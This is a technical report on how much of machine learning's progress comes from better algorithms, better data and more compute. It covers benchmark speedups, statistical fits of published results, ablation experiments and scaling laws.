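Trends in methods and chips are far too slow to explain an 88-fold fall in eleven months. At their usual rates, better methods would have accounted for a factor of 1.6 over that time and cheaper chips for a factor of 1.4, or 2.2 together. Much of the remaining factor of about 40 probably came from removing waste in the starting point, which entrants could do only once. The organizers had trained a 152-layer network for ten days on eight GPUs, with little reason to economize.

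DAWNBench also suggests that cutting operations does not cut time by the same proportion. By 2019 EfficientNet could match ResNet-50's accuracy with a tenth of the operations. Yet the fastest entry on Stanford DAWN's later leaderboard, which took 2 minutes and 38 seconds in March 2020, still used a version of ResNet-50. A design with fewer operations may leave a chip waiting for data, which removes much of the advantage.

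A recent repetition of GPT-2 gives a similar total to the AlexNet calculation. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU processors for a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026 his open-source project nanochat passed GPT-2's score on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests, after 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and cost about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. A week later, the nanochat leaderboard listed a time of 2.76 hours, after changes that included lower-precision numbers and larger batches.

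How much of the 600-fold comes from better training methods is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, offers a rough guess:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering for particular machines) × 8 (better training text) = 600

The essay's author, who has no experience training such models, chose the factors rather than measuring them, to show that they could plausibly multiply to the known total. Attributing a large share to the training text is still reasonable, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat was trained on selected educational material, which is closer to what CORE tests. Repeating the experiment with GPT-2's original text would probably give a much smaller saving.

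### Why effective compute grew so much more

A 480-fold or 600-fold gain is far smaller than the 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute that Hernandez and Brown estimated for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. The main difference is that their estimate includes the effect of increased spending.

They estimate how much computation, relative to AlexNet, researchers would have needed to match the largest systems of 2018 if they had kept the methods of 2012 and simply scaled them up, with larger networks, more data and some tuning.

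The table divides the improvement among chips, spending and better methods, assuming that the price-performance of chips doubles every two years. Chips and spending together account for the 300,000-fold growth in training compute, and the figure for better methods is the saving that ShuffleNet v2 achieved.

| Source | Factor, 2012 to 2018 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 8× | 0.9 |
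| More spending and more chips in parallel | 37,500× | 4.6 |
| Better methods | 25× | 1.4 |
| Total | 7.5 million× | 6.9 |

Without the spending, the gain is 8 × 25, or 200-fold. That is what a laboratory with a constant budget would have gained.

The total is doubtful for two reasons. The 300,000-fold factor relies on the disputed estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and the calculation assumes that the 25-fold saving measured on a small image network also holds for training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger in other fields. Hernandez and Brown think 25-fold is more likely too low than too high, because efficiency rose faster in translation and games, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how typical image recognition is.

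### Exchanging old and new software and machines

Another way to separate the effects of newer methods from those of newer machines is to run an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights, learned from 7,291 images, and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022, using digits from a similar collection because the original images were lost. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster (nearly three and a half orders of magnitude), but the network was hardly more accurate. It misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in 1989, and the different images may account for the gap.

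Karpathy then updated the method and kept the network about the same size. The rebuilt version had made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits. A loss function better suited to choosing between categories and a newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced this to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel in random directions, to add variety, reduced it to 43. Simpler arithmetic in each unit, together with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them, reduced it to 32. The improved version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation, so LeCun's group could have run it if they had known these methods.

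More data also reduced errors. With seven times as many images, the original method made about 54 errors and the updated one made 24. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that further large gains would require a bigger network, and so a bigger computer.

Dan Cireşan and colleagues had already tried a bigger network on a similar task in 2010. They used backpropagation, the standard training method since the 1980s, on a plain network without the special structure that image networks usually have. A GPU ran the training calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which let them train a network of 12 million weights on a constant supply of slightly distorted digits. The network misclassified 0.35% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which was the best published result at the time. Faster hardware did reduce errors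 here, because the researchers used it to train a larger network on more varied examples.

Researchers have compared software and hardware for longer in other parts of computing. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from fields including chess, Go, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers, and estimated that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had improved by about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and roughly half of that improvement came from faster machines. In factoring, a large hardware gain delivered little by one measure. Computing power rose 10,000-fold over two decades, while the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, or some 110 digits in all. Grace warned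 that such figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to record and report on problems where progress is fast.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured the contribution of hardware, which Grace mostly had to infer. It studied software that finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In a linear program every quantity can take any value, while in a mixed-integer program some must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks. This usually makes the problem much harder.

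To measure hardware, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III, a processor from around 2000, and on a modern machine, which was about 20 times as fast. To measure software, they ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the modern machine and took the best result from each generation on every problem. The new solvers were about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Combined with the hardware gain, the total speedup over two decades was about 180-fold for linear programs and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer ones.

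The speedups behind these averages varied widely. New software on a new machine was 33 times as fast as old software on an old machine for one problem, and 43,725 times as fast for another, because the old solver had examined 28,354 branches of possible solutions and the new one needed only one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a speedup of three to six orders of magnitude for the same kind of solver since the early 2000s, so Koch and colleagues' average is at the bottom of that range.

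The measured rate of software improvement can vary considerably with the choice of problems and years. Hernandez and Brown describe another test, on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, in which software speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues found is a doubling about every three and a half years. The faster figure covers an earlier period, and the head of a solver company designed the test and did the analysis.

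A similar experiment with SAT solvers, which check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, found that hardware and algorithms contributed about equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware, and that the two combinations solved a similar number of problems.

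Better software can also make up for slower hardware in chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test of the program Stockfish 8, which has a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware. It still rated about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a home computer from 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By the post's estimate, Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, so better software would have replaced two to three orders of magnitude of hardware.

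Running new software on an old machine is only half of the experiment, however. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a fuller version. An engine designed for fast machines may lose some of its advantage over older engines on slow ones, in which case some of the apparent progress in software depends on hardware. Existing ratings can't separate the two. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes that a major rating list included Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, but only on a machine of its own time. The difference between its rating and Stockfish's therefore reflects progress in both hardware and software.

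### Whether the AlexNet target was too easy

AlexNet's accuracy was a modest goal by 2019, so the 44-fold saving might reflect careful tuning for an easy target more than general progress. Some evidence supports this. The smoother learning-rate schedule gave a two- to fourfold saving for many networks, and shrinking ResNet-50 to fit the target gave another twofold. Dividing 44 by two and by the higher schedule figure of four leaves a saving of only about fivefold.

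But that would remove too much, because knowing how to set the learning rate and how large to make a network is part of a training method, and anyone who trains a network can benefit from it. Hernandez and Brown also point out that AlexNet was the only network in the comparison whose designers had optimized it for this level of accuracy, so more tuning for the target could only have made the newer networks look better. When they raised the target to ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that the target matters, and concluded that a low one understates progress. But the AlexNet and ResNet-50 targets both use ImageNet, so the similar halving times don't show how fast progress was on other tasks.

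Hernandez and Brown have a more fundamental reason to think 44-fold is too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever computation AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. They suggest that the first system to do something new often represents a larger advance than later reductions in the computation required. DQN, for instance, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. OpenAI's summary describes such advances as reducing the resources required from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

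The argument is plausible, but the figure of 1,000 is a guess, since nobody has trained such a version of DQN. Solvers provide firmer evidence, because the old programs can still be run on modern computers. Koch and colleagues found that, even on a modern computer, no old solver could solve 149 of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection within 24 hours. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers little. Across all their tests, only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have let them solve only those 14 more within two hours.

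Such a change is hard to express as a single factor. If a failure counts as one hour of work, the new solvers are 37 times as fast on this collection. If it counts as 24 hours, they are 335 times as fast, and if it counts as 100 times that, they are 8,125 times as fast. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the newly solvable problems separately from the 50-fold gain.

An old network given more computation usually improves a little, so machine learning has no list of problems that a program either solves or fails to solve. Hernandez and Brown propose fitting a scaling law to the old method and extrapolating to estimate how much computation it would need to match the new one. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest network anyone trained with the old method.

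## Separating the contribution of algorithms from that of computing power

Repeating an old result takes a separate experiment for every target. To cover a whole field at once, researchers collect the published scores of many systems and fit an equation that predicts each score from the system's training compute, training data and publication date. They attribute to better methods any improvement over time that compute and data don't explain. The two main studies of this kind found that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight or nine months, roughly twice as fast as in the AlexNet experiment. Later experiments suggest that much of this gain came from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute, so a laboratory gets the full benefit only with large training runs.

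### An equation for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected 124 networks tested on ImageNet. They took at most three from each paper and left out later copies of earlier networks, whose scores they found unreliable. Their measure of performance, P, is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which a network's first answer is correct. Without its term for random error, the equation is:

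P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With the fitted coefficients filled in:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The first number in each line sets the starting level, the second gives the yearly gain from better methods, and the third gives the gain from more compute or more images. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet the last two terms are zero. P is therefore 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of around 63%.

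Because the equation multiplies the two parts, a low value of either one limits accuracy. With the methods of 2012 and AlexNet's 1.28 million images, unlimited compute would bring σ(C) close to 1, but accuracy would not rise above 86%.

The ratio of two coefficients gives the pace of progress. A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamplings of their data, the doubling time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

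That interval becomes very wide when compounded over the seven years covered by the AlexNet experiment. A nine-month halving gives a saving of about 650-fold, but a 25-month halving gives tenfold and a four-month halving about two-million-fold. The measured 44-fold saving is within this range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The yearly gain in effective data (0.019) was too small to distinguish from zero, so there was no clear sign that networks learned more from each image. Nearly all the measured progress came from getting more out of each operation. The equation assumes a constant rate of progress because the data were too sparse to show whether the rate changed.

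### Dividing the credit

The equation can predict how accurate a network would be with new methods and old compute, or the reverse. Credit for an improvement is still hard to divide, because each change's contribution depends on which comes first. For AlexNet, the equation predicts an accuracy of 60.7% at the start, 71.1% with four years of better methods, 71.2% with a hundred times the compute, and 78.2% with both. Either change therefore adds about 10 percentage points if it comes first and about 7 if it comes second.

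| Order of the changes | Points gained from methods | Points gained from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Compute first | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Average | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Whichever change comes first appears more important. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. In this example it splits the 17.5 points almost equally. With three factors (methods, compute and data) there are six orders to average.

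Erdil and Besiroglu calculated these shares for pairs of well-known networks:

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none added |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

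Better methods account for most of the improvement in the first years after AlexNet. The later networks, BiT-L and ViT-e, used much more compute and larger image collections, and methods account for only a quarter to a third of their improvement over the best networks of the mid-2010s. Across the whole period, better methods and greater scale contributed about equally.

These shares describe gains in accuracy, so they can differ considerably from shares of effective compute. They also use the date as a stand-in for methods, so anything else that improved steadily over the decade, such as researchers' skill at choosing settings, is counted as an improvement in methods.

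### How the target changes the answer

The halving time also depends on the accuracy that a network has to reach. Using their fitted equation, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated it for five targets:

| Target accuracy (top-1) | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of more than ten, and nearly all of that difference comes from the last row. According to the equation, 2012 methods with AlexNet's images could never exceed 86%, so no amount of compute would get them to 88%. As a target approaches the limit of the old methods, the calculated saving grows without bound. The optimization problems that old solvers could not finish at all are a similar case.

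Fitting one equation to every system avoids having to pick a target, because it in effect averages over all of them. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), an essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, points out that this approach needs a lot of good data, which is seldom available, and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The same approach for language models

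Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results from 2012 to 2023, added tests of their own, and had enough information to use 231 models. All had scores on standard collections of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. The starting point was a scaling law for the loss L:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the error from having too little training text (D). The researchers represented better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, so a network of fixed size performs each year like a somewhat larger one from the year before.

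They tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

The data were not enough to tell whether newer methods made better use of parameters or of text. In refits to resampled data, higher estimates of one improvement came with lower estimates of the other, but estimates of their combined effect on compute varied less.

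Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Small changes in the rate greatly affect this figure, and a halving time of exactly 8.4 months would give only about 7,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive because their data contained no direct example of a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also warned against concluding from it that a very small model with all the latest methods could match a very large one.

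Training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, or six orders of magnitude, compared with 4.3 orders of magnitude from better methods. Compute's share of the progress is larger when measured by Shapley values. By that measure, larger networks and more training text explain 60% to 95% of the reduction in loss, depending on the pair of models, and better methods explain the rest. Methods account for 19% of the reduction from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. The researchers found no clear sign that methods had improved more slowly after 2018. They think the share of methods fell because spending on compute rose so fast.

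Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of the Transformer, which replaced recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has built-in controls over what the summary keeps. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage directly with one another. The estimated compute-equivalent gain from the Transformer was 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of ordinary progress. In the equation they used, this gain could vary only slightly with the size of the training run, an assumption that later experiments contradicted.

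### When laboratories are not equally good

Both studies assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this assumption could distort their results. A laboratory chooses how much data and compute to use partly based on how good its methods are. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, a fitted equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If better methods let laboratories manage with less data, the equation overestimates progress.

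Whitfill tested this with simulated results in which methods improved by 45% a year. The standard approach gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when data and the quality of methods were moderately correlated (0.5), and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative. The exact figures depend on a guess about how much the simulated laboratories differ.

Ho and colleagues' fit may overstate the pace of progress. They estimate that pace by dividing the yearly improvement by β, the exponent that describes how much extra text helps. Their fit gave a β of about 0.04, but experiments that varied the amount of text while holding methods fixed gave about 0.37. If the experimental value is right, the fit overstates the pace about ninefold.

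Correcting a ninefold overestimate of the growth rate would turn an eight-month halving into a six-year one and reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill described the calculation as very much a first pass, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size range of the models in their data. A total gain of only threefold would be hard to reconcile with the experiments on image networks or those on language models described below. Even so, Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that the objection was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

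More recent data confirm that developers differ a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies and models. On mathematics questions, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 186 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute on the study's main measure and an 11-fold increase on mathematics, while the compute behind the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold.

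### Removing one improvement at a time

As a remedy, Whitfill suggested experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In their first experiments, called ablations, they replaced one component at a time of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

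| Newer component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each unit | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

No single change reduced the computing power needed by as much as a factor of two, and the combined savings were smaller than the product of the separate ones. For four changes that separate a modern Transformer from an early one, that product was 3.55-fold, but the measured saving was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7-fold and the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

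Gundlach and colleagues use cars to explain the difference. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one modern part with an old one therefore exaggerates how much the modern part contributed to progress.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small networks, so the researchers used published estimates: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better training text, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, which is about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain from the statistical study.

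### Gains that grow with the size of the run

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. They subtracted 1.9 nats, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and found:

LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × compute⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × compute⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

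The larger exponent means the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 nats.

The Transformer's advantage is a scale-dependent gain that nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a saving proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093, or 0.28, and 10⁰·²⁸ is about 1.9. The proportion of compute saved by the newer components, or by the choice of rule for adjusting the weights, was about the same in runs of every size.

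The second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how laboratories divide compute between a larger network and more text. A recipe that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 put most extra compute into the network. With a hundred times the compute, it called for a network 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" recipe, which DeepMind published in 2022, increases both by about the same factor. The difference matters little in small runs but grows with scale. Ho and colleagues had already estimated that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

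Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between network and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the statistical study. The experiments therefore explain most but not all of the earlier estimate. An earlier version of the paper gave a total above 20,000-fold, which commentators still quote.

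The total depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. With the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A less favourable way of varying the gap gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the total throughout, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

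The LSTM baseline may also be too weak, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better tuning might reduce the gap. Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than these experiments show. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, cites two studies in which the compute saving from mixture-of-experts designs also grows with scale, reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had treated this saving as a constant factor of two.

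### Better data

The estimates for language models include savings from better training text. In the Epoch AI essay of February 2026, Ho argued that these savings may explain most of the recent gains. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the compute needed would have fallen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but the designs of the two models do not differ enough to make so large a gain plausible.

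Ho relies largely on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write more, and use existing models to generate examples of the tasks that new models should do well. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out the compute used to train BERT itself.

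In a September 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured the effects of newer text and newer training recipes separately. They took a publicly documented recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

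The comparison depends on the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than its predecessor, probably because the tests consist of ordinary English questions. The advantage of carefully filtered text may also shrink in larger runs. Patel and Han suggest that a big model has the capacity to learn from both good and poor text, and Forethought cites a study in which, given enough compute, not filtering at all worked best. Many changes to the recipes were also meant to keep very large runs from failing, and a small experiment would not show that benefit.

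This evidence applies mainly to language models since 2019. In the AlexNet experiment, every network was trained on the same 1.28 million images, so better data cannot explain any of the 44-fold reduction in training compute.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

When the gain from a better method depends on scale, that gain and the growth in compute are not independent factors. If a laboratory switches from LSTMs to Transformers and then only increases its compute budget a thousandfold, its advantage over LSTMs grows another sevenfold (1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9) without any new discovery. A study that tracks efficiency by date would record that sevenfold increase as progress in methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of this kind.

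The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with mixture-of-experts designs. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Newer estimates have the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers more recent models, assumes that algorithmic improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because the data were too limited to test other assumptions.

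Gains of different kinds can overlap even in runs of the same size. Patel and Han found separate savings for text and recipes that would multiply to 44-fold. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025, they found an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a laboratory with a small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have produced only about a 20-fold gain. Hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years improves 32-fold over the same period. At the scale of the leading models, the same methods produced a gain of several thousand-fold.

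### Methods that need the right machine

Scale-dependent methods are easy to overlook because a small test may show little or no benefit. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that when Andrej Karpathy modernized the 1989 digit reader, a miniature Transformer limited to the original amount of compute performed poorly. A researcher who had tried one on a 1989 workstation would have had good reason to abandon it, yet related designs later set records on ImageNet.

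The type of machine matters as well as its size. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out the main methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors spent much of their time waiting for data. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2000s, when researchers began to use GPUs.

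Hooker illustrates the effect with two projects that learned to recognize cats in images. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Dividing that saving between hardware and software makes little sense, since the group had to write its program specifically for GPUs.

The Transformer benefits in a similar way, because it can process all the words of a training passage at once, while an LSTM must process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so this advantage is in addition to the one they measured.

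Good ideas may also fail because they don't suit current chips. Deleting individual weights from a trained network can make many of its operations unnecessary, but Hooker notes that the chips of 2020 mostly could not skip those operations, so the network ran no faster. Capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, were difficult to train on chips specialized for ordinary networks, and nobody knows how well they would have done on hardware built for them. Developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for methods that many customers already use.

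## How much performance improves with each tenfold increase in computing power

Statistical studies of published systems have to separate the effects of scale from those of methods. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one type of system at many sizes with the same method. In such experiments, error usually follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the error by the same factor. For language models, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. The effect of that reduction on a model's abilities is much harder to predict than the reduction itself.

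### Ten times the data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same dataset, covering two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best network size at each step. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Once a network had enough examples to do better than guessing, its error followed

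error = a × m⁻ᵇ

where m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and b is the exponent that sets how fast the error falls.

| Task | Exponent b | Cut in error from 10× the data | Cut from 100× the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, word by word | 0.066 | 14% | 26% |
| Language modelling, letter by letter | 0.094 | 19% | 35% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 45% |
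| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 75% |
| Image recognition, top-1 | 0.309 | 51% | 76% |
| Image recognition, top-5 | 0.488 | 67% | 89% |

The rows are only loosely comparable because each field measures error differently. Even the two image rows, which describe the same networks and photographs, differ a lot.

With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing, so the curve starts only above that point. It should eventually flatten, because ambiguous or mislabelled examples should leave some error that no amount of data removes, but none of the real tasks got that far.

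Training on more data usually requires a larger network, so compute has to grow faster than data. In the word-by-word models, the best network size grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.69. If compute is proportional to network size times the amount of data, ten times the data takes about 49 times the compute, and ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 9%.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that networks and GPUs had grown since AlexNet, while the standard training set still had about a million pictures. They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures from a Google collection, which software had labelled with an error rate of roughly 20%, then adapted the networks to finding objects in photographs. The score rose by roughly the same number of points with each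 roughly threefold increase in data, and went from 31.9 to 36.8 (out of 100) between 30 million and 300 million pictures.

The gain on ImageNet was small. Training first on the 300 million images raised top-1 accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, so about 250 times as many pictures removed only 8% of the errors. At the rate Hestness and colleagues measured, they would have removed over 80%. One reason for the difference is that the extra pictures were poorer training data. In the object-detection test, a network trained on 30 million of them scored lower than one trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs (31.9 against 34.5). Sun and colleagues also thought their figures understated the value of data, because they had kept settings suited to small datasets and stopped training early, after two months on 50 GPUs.

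### What an exponent of 0.05 means

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, related loss directly to compute. Their Transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Across eight orders of magnitude of compute, the loss followed

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula assumes that a laboratory divides the compute well between a larger network and more text. The network's shape mattered little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent.

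| Increase in compute | Loss is multiplied by | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100× | 0.79 | 21% |
| 10,000× | 0.63 | 37% |
| 1,000,000× | 0.50 | 50% |

For a model with a loss of 3 nats, a hundred times the compute would lower the loss to 2.4 nats and raise the typical probability it assigns to the right token from about 5% to about 9%. Ten thousand times the compute would lower the loss to 1.9 nats and raise that probability to about 15%.

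These percentages apply to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the avoidable loss would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might greatly improve quality. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to a Transformer's avoidable loss. On that curve, using a hundred times the compute removes 35% of the avoidable loss, and using ten thousand times removes 58%.

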